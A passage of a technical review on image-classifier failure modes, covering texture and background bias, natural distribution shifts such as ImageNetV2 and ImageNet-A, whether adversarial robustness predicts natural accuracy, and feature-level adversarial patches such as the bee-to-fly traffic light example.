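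These results come from two convolutional architectures from before 2020, and later work suggests they may not generalize. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, cites evidence that classifiers are more sensitive to small changes at low frequencies than at high ones, which seems to contradict the 2019 maps. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured sensitivity by splitting a network's gradient into frequencies, and found that which frequencies a network is sensitive to depends on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. That could explain the disagreement, and it means researchers have to measure each new model separately.

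### Texture and shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) describes a test of whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) rely more on texture or shape. The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine the shape of one class with the texture of a second. When a standard ResNet-50 classified a cat with elephant skin, it gave "Indian elephant" a softmax value of 63.9%, "indri" 26.4% and "black swan" 9.6%, leaving almost nothing for any kind of cat. The researchers concluded that ImageNet-trained CNNs strongly favour texture, while people favour shape. The same architecture relied on shape when they trained it on a repainted version of ImageNet, so the preference for texture came at least partly from the training data.

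This became a standard account of how such networks differ from people. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute it on three grounds. The repainted pictures carried colour and pieces of outline along with the texture. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture than the shape did. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

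They weakened one cue at a time instead of making cues compete. To disrupt shape, they cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 by 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. To reduce texture, they smoothed surfaces while keeping edges. They also removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted 800 pictures into 16 categories. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and networks kept. ConvNeXt V2 is a recent convolutional network, and "modern training" means training for longer with more varied changes to the images.

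| Viewer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
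| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Performance dropped most for all the networks when local shape was removed. Modern training removed much of this weakness in ResNet-50, and CLIP came closest to people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the 2018 test may have measured reliance on small pieces of shape that style transfer carried over with the texture.

The comparison between columns is less secure than that between rows, because the edits were not equally strong. By the researchers' measures, shuffling on the 6 by 6 grid left about 18% of the shape information, while smoothing left about 52% of the texture. Some of the difference between 27.6% and 79.5% may therefore arise because the edits removed more shape than texture. Shuffling also adds artificial straight edges, and some modern training methods use similar-looking changes, which could inflate the scores of networks trained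 with them. The researchers acknowledge both problems. They also found that networks did better when only shape remained than when only texture did, which supports their view.

The 2018 test also shows something different from the 2025 test: which cue a network follows when two conflict, rather than how much worse it performs when one cue is weakened. A network could follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still classify images well without texture when the shape is intact. Reliance on each cue also varies with the subject of the pictures. In the 2025 tests, networks for medical images depended more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images more on texture. "Biased towards texture" is therefore too broad a description of how image classifiers fail, even if it correctly describes how ResNet-50 classified the cat.

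### Backgrounds

Background swaps come closer to the definition of a failure mode, because a person can say exactly what is behind an object. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped ImageNet classes into nine kinds, such as dog, insect and vehicle. They cut the object out of each test picture and made two versions, one with a background from another picture of the same class and one with a background from a picture of a random class. Both versions involve the same cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a misleading background.

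The difference was between 6 and 14 percentage points for ImageNet-trained networks and between 13 and 22 for networks trained only on the nine groups. The researchers could not fully explain why the latter did worse. One ImageNet-trained network classified 96.2% of the original pictures correctly, 82.3% with a new background from the same class and 76.3% with a random one. Without the same-class control, the full 20-point loss would have seemed to come from the wrong background, when only 6 points came from the change of background class.

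Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found one that made the network predict the background's class. Some backgrounds worked on many objects, and the most effective insect background made the network label up to 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. The 87.5% figure is a worst case found by search, as with adversarial perturbations, so it is weak evidence of how often backgrounds mislead a network in ordinary use. But each result is a picture that a person can look at and describe, unlike a perturbation.

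Training on pictures with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points. Adversarial training did not reduce reliance on backgrounds. A network can thus become much harder to fool with faint perturbations and still misclassify objects because of their backgrounds, which is evidence that the two weaknesses are largely separate.

Xiao's group found that more accurate networks were less easily misled by backgrounds, but backgrounds still mislead newer models. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. They pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds with the original object removed, and ranked each pairing by the distance between the object's class and the background's original class. Accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew, by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest pairings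 to the furthest. The decline remained after they controlled for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample, for visible seams around it.

Bersch and colleagues calculated the distance from the class directions in the last layers of ten trained classifiers, so it is not quite one that a person would recognise. When they used distances from a dictionary-like hierarchy of word meanings instead, the curve had a different shape. For some backgrounds, more often human surroundings than natural scenes, accuracy rose as the distance grew. Unfamiliar backgrounds cause errors on average, but a particular scene may not.

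They also looked inside one vision transformer to see whether it had missed the object. In some errors, many of the picture's patches still matched the correct class, but the final prediction was wrong. The correct class was among the top five predictions in 98.7% of these cases. The researchers raised overall accuracy by 5.7 points with a rule that compared how compactly the patches supporting each of the top two classes clustered, but they chose the rule's settings on the same pictures. Most of the decline with distance came from other errors, in which few patches matched the object. Unlike the swap alone, this analysis separates objects that the network missed from objects that it detected but left out of its final prediction.

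### Pose

Photographers tend to show objects from familiar angles, so a training set may contain thousands of upright buses and hardly any on their sides. Michael Alcorn and colleagues (2019) rendered three-dimensional models of familiar objects in unusual poses and found that networks trained on ImageNet often misclassified them. Unlike cutting and pasting, rendering lets a program turn the object by an exact angle without changing its surface, the lighting or the background. However, a rendered bus may differ from a photographed one in ways that affect the network's classification.

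A pose is easy to describe, and the obvious remedy for the errors it causes is to train on rotated objects, though this may cover only the angles in the training set. Modas gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures rotated by up to 10 degrees, which may still fail at larger angles. Rotating a flat picture also doesn't bring new sides of the object into view, as rotating the object itself does. Even a high error rate over all possible poses would not measure how often an overturned bus will appear in front of a camera.

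### Side effects and untested causes

An edit can introduce changes that the experimenter did not intend and viewers do not notice. The published ImageNet-C pictures are JPEG files, and JPEG compression slightly alters pixel values. Ford and colleagues took a network trained with Gaussian noise and tested it on the most severe noise in the benchmark. It classified 57% of the pictures correctly when they added the noise directly but only 10% when they used the published files, though people can hardly tell the two versions apart.

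The file format can also change the conclusion. On the most severe fog, training with noise appeared to lower ImageNet accuracy by 11 points when the researchers applied the fog directly, but by less than 3 points on the published files, which are compressed. A study that used only those files could have missed most of the harm. A control such as Xiao's same-class background helps, but it accounts only for side effects that both versions share.

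Careful editing still tests only the causes that someone has thought of. If Ford's and Yin's groups had measured only noise and blur, adversarial training would have looked like a general improvement on damaged pictures. The benchmark also happened to include fog and contrast, and those tests showed that the improvement was not general. Wiles and colleagues used a search that generates its own descriptions and found a condition, flies on flowers, that a fixed list of edits would probably not include.

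## Errors on natural photographs, and whether adversarial robustness predicts them

A natural distribution shift is a difference between training and test photographs that comes from how people took or collected them, not from editing. Such shifts include variation that nobody planned, but researchers have less control over them than over edits. Several test sets for ImageNet classifiers contain natural shifts, and researchers have used them to check whether models that resist adversarial perturbations also make fewer mistakes on ordinary photographs.

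### Four test sets

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNetV2, a test set intended to have no shift from the original validation set. The researchers repeated the steps that had produced the original. They took candidates from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that was also a source for ImageNet, and kept to photographs uploaded in a similar period. Paid online workers saw 48 candidates at a time and picked those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who picked it was its selection frequency. The researchers mixed in original ImageNet pictures to measure their selection frequencies too, then drew ten new pictures per class with a similar spread of selection frequencies.

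Accuracy on the 10,000 new pictures was about 12 percentage points lower on average, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.1 points on the new one. If years of reuse had led researchers to overfit the old set, later models should have gained less on the new set than on the old one.

The researchers then drew two more test sets from the same pool, using different rules.

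| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original set's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets have correct labels, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between them, so accuracy on ImageNet-like photographs depends heavily on how obvious the pictures are. The size of the original drop is also open to dispute. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) cites a later estimate by Engstrom and colleagues, who looked for statistical bias in the replication and put the drop below 3.6 points.

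ImageNetV2 can show that a model is sensitive to small differences in how pictures are selected, but not why the harder pictures are difficult. Recht and colleagues suggest object size, photo filters and unusual poses as causes, but don't test them. In a small check on their matching CIFAR-10 set, people did about as well on the new pictures as on the old ones, so the new pictures may be harder only for models.

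ObjectNet's makers instead varied known properties of the photographs. Workers photographed household objects in their own homes, and *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) notes that the collectors controlled the background, rotation and viewpoint. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet, and Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, cite a fall in accuracy of 40–45% for ImageNet-trained models. Because all three properties change together, the overall score doesn't show how much each one contributes.

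ImageNet-R contains 30,000 artistic renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, according to *Prompting without Panic* (2025). Paintings and sculptures roughly keep an object's shape but change its surface, so the set can test whether a network depends on how real materials look. It is a natural shift only in the sense that nobody made it by editing existing test pictures.

### Why ImageNet-A scores are not error rates

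ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unedited photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, chosen from those that ResNet-50 misclassified. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded photographs that users had already labelled on sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph and deleted it if the networks classified any crop correctly, or if either gave the correct class a softmax value above 15%. They then kept at most 15 photographs for each confusion between classes, such as Persian cat and lynx, and chose clear, correctly labelled examples by hand. They started with 81,413 dragonfly photographs. The ResNet-50 filter reduced these to 8,925 and the cap reduced them to 1,452, of which they kept 80.

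An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 2.17% on the finished set, while ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on standard photographs of the same classes. The low score results from the selection rule and does not measure how often the network fails in use. The 11% of dragonfly photographs that passed the first filter is not an error rate either, because wrong user labels would raise it and the requirement that all ten crops fail would lower it.

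The set is better suited to testing whether different models share mistakes. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images, scored only about 2%, whereas estimated human accuracy is roughly 90%. Natural errors can therefore transfer from one network to another, as adversarial perturbations often do.

### Accuracy beyond what the standard test predicts

More accurate models usually do better on every test set, so a high score on new photographs may only reflect a model's general accuracy. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, making about a billion predictions. The models included 78 trained in the ordinary way on the standard ImageNet data, 86 that used a method meant to increase robustness, and 30 trained on much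 more data.

The natural conditions included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and sets of video frames. The artificial ones included 38 kinds of image corruption, a version of ImageNet with altered textures, and PGD perturbations at four budgets (0.5/255 and 2/255 in ℓ∞, 0.1 and 0.5 in ℓ2).

For each natural test set, they plotted the ordinary models' accuracy on the standard set against their accuracy on the new one. They rescaled each accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, and fitted a straight line. On ImageNetV2 the line accounted for practically all of the variation between ordinary models, and on ObjectNet for 95% of it. Call the accuracy that the line predicts β. A model's effective robustness is then

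ρ = measured accuracy on the new set − β(accuracy on the standard set)

Recht's simpler line, without the rescaling, predicts ImageNetV2 accuracy as 1.11 times standard accuracy, minus 20.2 points. For example, ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the standard set, so the line predicts 66.7% on ImageNetV2. It scored 67.0%, so its effective robustness is 0.3 points, or practically none.

As an invented example, suppose a new training method lowers a network's accuracy from 76% to 70% on the standard set and from 64% to 60% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 57.5% on ImageNetV2 for a model at 70% on the standard set, so effective robustness is 2.5 points, even though the network has become less accurate on the new photographs. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new photographs, which here is −4 points. A method is useful only if both numbers are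 positive.

Few methods in their study met that standard. On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, almost all the models stayed close to the line, whatever their architecture or training method. The main exceptions among the more accurate models were trained on much more data, but their gains were small, such as 2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes. More data did not always help, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Training on fewer ImageNet images lowered accuracy but left the models on the same line.

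For the models outside the ordinary group, the researchers correlated effective robustness on ImageNetV2 with effective robustness on the artificial tests. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for PGD perturbations. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other can account for, which is about 6% for corruptions and 0.25% for perturbations. The other natural test sets gave similar results overall.

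Accuracy on some individual tests, such as those with blurred or brightened pictures, correlated more strongly with accuracy on new datasets than the averages did. Yet models trained with blur or brightness changes had no substantial effective robustness on those datasets, so the researchers caution against reading the correlation as causal.

Recht's group had already found a hint of this on CIFAR-10. Mądry's adversarially trained model fell almost exactly on the line relating the other models' accuracy on the old test set to their accuracy on the new one. For a model with the 87.3% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported on the old set, the line predicts about 75% on the new one, compared with 88% for an ordinary model at 95.2%. On those figures, adversarial training would lower accuracy by 8 points on the old test set and 13 on the new one.

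Accuracy on ImageNet-A doesn't rise linearly with accuracy on standard ImageNet. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, but above that level, each extra percentage point on standard ImageNet goes with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. Later architectures quickly closed the gap, which suggests that many of the pictures were hard mainly for the generation of networks used to select them.

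### What a correlation across models leaves open

The correlations compare models with one another, so they can't show whether one model's adversarial and natural errors have a common cause. Suppose an ordinary network misclassifies 1,000 photographs, 100 of them because it relies on a fragile texture that perturbations also exploit. Adversarial training stops the network relying on that texture and corrects those 100 errors, but it also makes the network rely more on backgrounds, which causes 100 new errors and leaves natural accuracy unchanged. If this happened to many networks, adversarial robustness would not predict natural accuracy, even though a tenth of each network's original errors had the same cause as its adversarial ones.

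A correlation also can't reveal a weakness that every model has to the same degree, because it depends on differences between models. Even a strong correlation would not prove that the two kinds of error have a common cause, since larger networks or more varied data might improve both scores for unrelated reasons.

Recht and colleagues give a simple model of how the straight lines could arise without revealing anything about causes. Each picture has a difficulty, normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each classifier has a skill s. If the chance of a correct answer depends only on skill minus difficulty, then

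accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution used earlier for noise. Take σ = 1, and let the average difficulty be 0 on the old set and 0.5 on the new one. A classifier of skill 1 then scores 76% and 64%, and one of skill 1.35 scores 83% and 73%, close to real results for ImageNet and ImageNetV2. "Difficulty" could stand for small objects, odd poses or anything else. The researchers say that this model isn't meant as the true explanation, but it shows how little a good fit reveals about why pictures are hard.

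For a more direct test, researchers could reduce one network's reliance on a fragile pattern, list the photographs it newly gets right or wrong, and check whether the pattern was present in them. Taori's totals don't contain that information. They do show that, for the models in that study, scores under PGD would have been almost no help in choosing a classifier for photographs like those in ImageNetV2.

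### Adversarial training and spurious cues

A spurious correlation links a label to an incidental cue, such as the background, in the training data but not in general. Moayeri and colleagues argue that adversarial training can make a model rely more on such cues, because an attacker must divide the perturbation budget among the cues a model uses.

Their theory concerns a linear model that predicts a number from "core" features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which only correlate with the core features. As with the weighted sums earlier, an ℓ∞ attack can move the prediction by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For an ℓ2 attack, the limit is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

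Suppose a classifier can use one core feature and one spurious feature, and the spurious feature is always an exact multiple of the core one in the training data. The three rules below then make the same predictions on unaltered data, but an attacker can shift their predictions by different amounts.

| Spurious feature | Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature | Largest shift, ℓ2 attack | Largest shift, ℓ∞ attack |
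|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scale as core | 1 | 0 | ε | ε |
| Same scale as core | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71ε | ε |
| Three times the scale | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33ε | 0.33ε |

Under ℓ2 attacks, splitting the weight between the core feature and the spurious cue reduces the damage, so adversarial training favours using both. Splitting does not help under ℓ∞ attacks, which can change every feature by the full budget. Adversarial training then favours the spurious cue only if it varies over a larger range than the core feature, because it then needs a smaller weight. Real spurious cues match the core feature imperfectly, so using them also lowers accuracy somewhat, but this loss becomes more worthwhile as the budget grows.

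The researchers tested this on images with 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, which covered two sizes of ResNet, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and five perturbation budgets per norm. On ImageNet-9, the background test that Xiao's group built, the gap in accuracy between same-class and random backgrounds was larger than in the ordinary network for nine of the ten ℓ2 models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models. One ℓ2 model lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the background was changed to a random one, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

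Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, gave a similar result. The scene matches the kind of bird in 95% of the training pictures but only half of the test pictures. The researchers retrained only the last layer of each network on Waterbirds. Mismatched backgrounds then hurt all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models more than they hurt the ordinary models.

They also tested models on ObjectNet, which lacks familiar backgrounds and viewpoints, and on ImageNet-C, which corrupts images but leaves the background in place. Adversarially trained models kept a smaller share of their standard accuracy than ordinary models did on ObjectNet, but about the same share on ImageNet-C. They attribute the difference to ObjectNet breaking spurious correlations.

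The ObjectNet result is less convincing than it looks, because less accurate models can lose a larger share of their accuracy even without adversarial training. On ImageNetV2, for instance, AlexNet kept 78% of its standard accuracy, while the best network in Recht's study kept 87%. It would be fairer to compare adversarially trained models with ordinary models of equal accuracy, as in Taori's method. Lower accuracy could also explain part of the ImageNet-9 gap, since Xiao's group found that backgrounds mislead weaker networks more easily. But it does not obviously explain why ℓ2 training had a larger effect than ℓ∞ training, a difference the theory predicts.

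In a further experiment, a spurious cue made networks more robust to attack, although such cues are usually considered a source of adversarial weakness. The researchers tinted CIFAR-10 pictures so that five classes were usually slightly red and the other five slightly green, and trained networks on them. The more reliable the tint, the better the networks withstood attacks on test pictures with the same link between tint and class. The benefit was up to four times as large under attack as on pictures that weren't attacked. A network can therefore score better on an adversarial test because it uses a cue that would fail on pictures without that link.

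### Shifts on which adversarial training helps

The link between adversarial training and spurious cues also has exceptions in theoretical work. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied linear classifiers on data with one core feature and one spurious feature. They varied how cleanly each feature separates the two classes, and how often the spurious feature agrees with the label in training. They trained one classifier on clean data, used it to compute perturbations, and trained a second on the perturbed data. They tested the second classifier on data where the spurious feature agreed with the label only half the time.

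When the spurious feature was very reliable in training and also easier to separate, perturbations of either norm made the classifier worse on the balanced data. But ℓ∞ perturbations could improve it when the spurious feature was only moderately reliable, or when the core feature was easier to separate. The same pattern appeared with ordinary step-by-step adversarial training. All the data were synthetic, with two input numbers per example, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure how separable features are in real images. Their result shows that the trade-off isn't inevitable, but we can't use it to predict whether a photograph classifier will show the trade-off.

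One of Taori's two tests with real images measures consistency between nearby video frames, which look almost the same to people. For each clip, the researchers counted a model's worst prediction among about 20 frames around a chosen one. On two video datasets, adversarially trained models beat the accuracy expected from their results on the chosen frames by an average of 6.7 and 4.9 points. This makes sense, because neighbouring frames differ only slightly, as a perturbed picture does from its original. However, relative robustness was negative, averaging −8.5 and −0.7 points for the ResNet-50 models. Adversarial training made the networks steadier, but they still got fewer of the worst frames right than ordinary networks did.

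The other example is ImageNet-R, where the evidence for a benefit is stronger. One network, trained on PGD perturbations and with extra layers to remove noise from its internal features, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7, so it classified more of the artworks correctly than the network it was derived from. The extra layers may account for part of the gain. The reduced dependence on fine detail that Yin's group found may also explain it, since a painting or sculpture often lacks such detail.

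On ImageNet-A, adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.17% to 1.68%. This is weak evidence of harm, because the difference is about 37 of the 7,500 pictures and the set was chosen to defeat that architecture, but there is no sign of a benefit. The effect of adversarial training on natural errors seems to depend on how the new pictures differ from the training pictures. It can help if they differ in fine detail and hurt if they differ in background.

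### Labelling the causes of natural errors

Some researchers have looked at new photographs one by one to understand the errors, which a lower score does not explain. Hendrycks and colleagues viewed tens of thousands of candidates for ImageNet-A and noticed that networks seemed to link wood with nails, snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Networks also appeared to apply some visual concepts too broadly, for example by calling tricycles bicycles or circles. In different frames of a swimming alligator, the prediction changed to a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

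People can understand and check these descriptions. But the researchers drew them from pictures that a model got wrong, and did not count how often they also fit pictures it got right. If most shovel photographs contain snow, many misclassified ones will too. To show that snow is a failure mode, they would need to compare error rates on shovel photographs with and without it.

*ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) added human labels to the entire ImageNet validation set for 16 factors, including pose, background and lighting. It compared about 2,200 models and found broadly similar weaknesses across architectures and training methods. Training on pictures with randomly altered colours made models better with unusual colour and brightness, but worse with unusual poses. The labels give an error rate for each factor but don't prove that the factor causes the errors, since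 a photograph of an object in an unusual pose may also be darker or more cluttered.

Some apparent classifier errors are labelling errors. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed the mistakes that leading models still made on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per picture. They judged that nearly half were not mistakes, while about 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers. Anyone looking for failure modes in the uncorrected list might therefore mistake patterns in the labelling for patterns in the models' errors.

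The other test sets reduce this problem in different ways. Recht's group manually removed wrongly labelled pictures from ImageNetV2 but pointed out that many ImageNet classes have no exact definition. ImageNet-A leaves out overlapping classes such as "bee" and "honeycomb", and graduate students memorised its class list so that they could reject photographs showing several listed objects. Taori and colleagues cite a reanalysis of ObjectNet by Ali Borji, who found possible label faults but still measured a substantial drop in accuracy after allowing for them. They also cite experiments in which people did about equally well on the original ImageNet and on ImageNetV2. Label faults therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the drops on these sets, even if they matter a good deal for the last few per cent of errors on ImageNet itself.

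### Vision-language models and later results

Taori's group concluded in 2020 that models trained on even a thousand times more data were still far from closing the gaps. Models trained on captioned pictures soon came closer. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, calculated the average share of its ImageNet accuracy that each model kept under natural shifts and under artificial ones such as blur, noise and altered textures.

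| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Share kept, natural shifts | Share kept, artificial shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC (pictures and captions) | 85.7% | 97.3% | Not reported |
| CLIP, large vision transformer (pictures and captions) | 75.5% | 93.8% | 67.6% |
| EfficientNet-L2 (300 million extra pictures) | 88.3% | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 42.3% | 47.1% |
| ResNet-50, listed as "Adv-Smooth" | 44.3% | 38.8% | 64.7% |

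Resistance to artificial shifts was a poor guide to performance on natural ones. CLIP and ResNet-34 have similar accuracy on ImageNet, but CLIP kept more than twice as much of its accuracy under natural shifts, so general accuracy can't explain the difference. Under artificial shifts, CLIP's advantage was much smaller, and EfficientNet-L2 did better than CLIP. The "Adv-Smooth" network, whose name suggests adversarial training, kept far more of its accuracy under artificial shifts than under natural ones.

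Part of CLIP's advantage may come from the contents of its training data. Feuer and colleagues count sketches and clip art as natural shifts, and the 400 million captioned pictures CLIP was trained on may well include many of both. If so, drawings differ less from CLIP's training data than from that of a model trained only on ImageNet photographs.

Spurious cues are still a problem for pretrained models. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that models found spurious cues much harder than the other shifts it tested, even when several other shifts occurred together. Pretraining raised a ResNet-50's average score from 60.1 to 82.6 on controlled datasets but only from 52.6 to 67.8 on real-world ones. Large general-purpose vision models also did well on the controlled datasets but were often less effective on the real-world ones.

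Researchers still use the older test sets. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), for example, evaluates CLIP on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The finding that more varied training data helps has held up better than the claim that no available model nearly closes the gap. Taori's near-zero correlation and Moayeri's background results come from earlier ImageNet classifiers. Testing whether they apply to vision-language models would require comparing versions of the same model with and without adversarial training, on photographs that people have labeled with the background, pose and other likely causes of error.

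## Optimised patches that people can describe

An optimiser can find errors that a test set misses because nobody has photographed the scenes that cause them, but when limited to small perturbations, it rarely produces anything meaningful to a person. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) instead optimised visible patterns to cause a chosen error, described what they saw in the patterns, and tried to cause the same error with photographs of real objects.

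### Patches from an image generator

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that makes a classifier give a chosen wrong label when pasted into a picture. In 2017, Tom Brown and colleagues optimised patches pixel by pixel so that a single patch worked on many pictures. Patches made this way tend to contain fine, jumbled patterns that a person can see clearly without being able to say what they show.

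Casper and colleagues made their patches with BigGAN, an image generator network that turns a list of numbers into a picture, layer by layer. They kept its weights fixed and optimised a change to the values inside one of its layers, along with a slight change to its input. Changing one of these internal values can alter the colour or shape of a whole object rather than a single pixel. They call the resulting patterns feature-level adversaries.

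The optimisation looks for the change δ that gives the lowest value of

average over x, t and l of [ L( C(A), target ) + R(A) ]

Here A is the picture with the patch inserted, C is the classifier under attack, L is the cross-entropy loss for the target class, and R is a group of extra terms. The average runs over source pictures x, random alterations t (such as blur, noise, rotation and colour changes) and random positions l. PGD computes a new perturbation for each picture, but here a single δ has to work across all of them, so it cannot depend on features peculiar to one photograph.

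The terms in R influence what the patch looks like. Each has a weight λ that the researchers choose.

| Term in R | What it measures | Effect on the patch |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ · total variation | Differences between neighbouring pixel values | Less fine, noisy detail |
| λ₂ · discriminator loss | How easily a network trained to spot generated pictures recognises the patch as one | Looks more realistic |
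| λ₃ · entropy | How widely a second classifier spreads its prediction when it sees the patch alone | Looks like one particular thing |
| −λ₄ · cross-entropy for the target class | How strongly the second classifier rejects the target label for the patch alone | Does not look like the target class |

Entropy is 0 when the second classifier assigns all probability to one class and about 6.9 when it gives all 1,000 ImageNet classes equal probability. The last term has a minus sign, so minimising R pushes the patch away from the target class. Without this term, a patch meant to make the network classify an image as "fly" could turn into an exaggerated fly, which would reveal little about the network's mistakes. The researchers used adversarially trained networks as the second classifier because they produced patches that were easier to interpret, in line with the earlier findings about recognisable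 changes.

The last three terms, which the researchers call disguise terms, do not always work. One patch, meant to make a network output "pufferfish", clearly shows a crane (the bird), and the network classifies it as a crane at full size. But its colouring also resembles a pufferfish's. Casper and colleagues suspect that shrinking the patch hides the finer, crane-like details and makes the pufferfish-like ones more prominent.

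Researchers attacked a ResNet-50 with patches covering a sixteenth of the picture, testing 250 patches for each of seven versions of the method. The pixel-by-pixel version raised the network's confidence in the target class the least. Ordinary photographs of the target class, shrunk to the same size, produced an average confidence of 0.24%, so the optimised patches have a much larger effect than a small picture of the target does.

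The patches also worked to some extent when printed. The researchers made 100, printed the ten most effective and photographed each beside nine household objects. The classifier's average confidence in the target class was 31%, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, so some combinations of patch and object worked well and others hardly at all.

### From coloured balls to a traffic light

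In the best-known example, the researchers tried to make the network classify bees as flies. A patch optimised pixel by pixel contained fine patterns and no coherent objects, while the patch from the generator showed coloured circles. The researchers guessed that the network associated the combination of a bee and colourful balls with the label "fly", and that a traffic light, which also has coloured circles, would have the same effect. When they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, the network's classification changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence.

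A copy/paste test checks a predicted misclassification by pasting one natural image into another. This is stricter than showing that a patch works, because the prediction concerns a new picture and comes from a description in words. For these tests, Casper and colleagues used patches made without the three disguise terms. They also found that blue objects could make the network mistake Indian elephants for African ones.

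The patches seem to have provided information that a simpler method did not. The researchers also computed pictures that maximised the network's score for "fly" or "African elephant" without starting from a bee or an Indian elephant. They saw little that resembled a traffic light in the fly pictures, and no more blue in the African elephant pictures than in the Indian elephant ones. This makes sense if the error depends on the combination of the original animal and the added feature, since the network need not classify a traffic light alone as a fly. However, the researchers already knew what to look for when they judged these pictures.

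### How far the traffic light supports the description

The two percentages in the bee example refer to different classes. If the network gave "bee" 55%, it could already have given "fly" as much as 45%. Bees and flies are also easy to confuse, as Wiles and colleagues found with flies on flowers. The traffic light may therefore have changed a decision that was already close.

The published examples are also the most successful ones. For each kind of attack, the researchers pasted an object into 50 photographs of the source class, displayed the six with the largest rise in confidence, and reported averages for only those six. Suppose, with invented figures, that an object changed the confidence in "fly" at random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best six of 50 would still show an average rise of about 16 points. Random variation is unlikely to explain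 a jump to 97%, but the definition of a failure mode requires an error rate, which can't be calculated from the selected examples.

People also selected the objects. They looked at the patches, thought of objects that resembled them, and tried up to ten natural patches for most attacks. In a later paper, the same group counted three of the four kinds of copy/paste attack as successful. The exception was meant to make the classifier mistake traffic lights for flies.

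Even a reliable effect would not show that the coloured circles caused it, because the traffic light also covers part of the picture. Hiding a bee's stripes might be enough to make the bee look more like a fly. Other objects of the same size would be good controls, as would a traffic light with its lamps painted grey.

Casper and colleagues raise a related worry, that a patch might work through hidden patterns instead of the parts people notice. Ilyas and colleagues' experiments with relabelled pictures make this a serious possibility. The copy/paste test helps because the traffic light photograph contains no pattern computed to fool the network. But it can still contain ordinary fine detail that affects the network and people overlook.

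### Searching through natural pictures

*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) replaces the human guess with a search called SNAFUE. For each pair of classes, such as envelope and carton, it works as follows:

1. Optimise 30 patches through the generator and keep the ten most effective.
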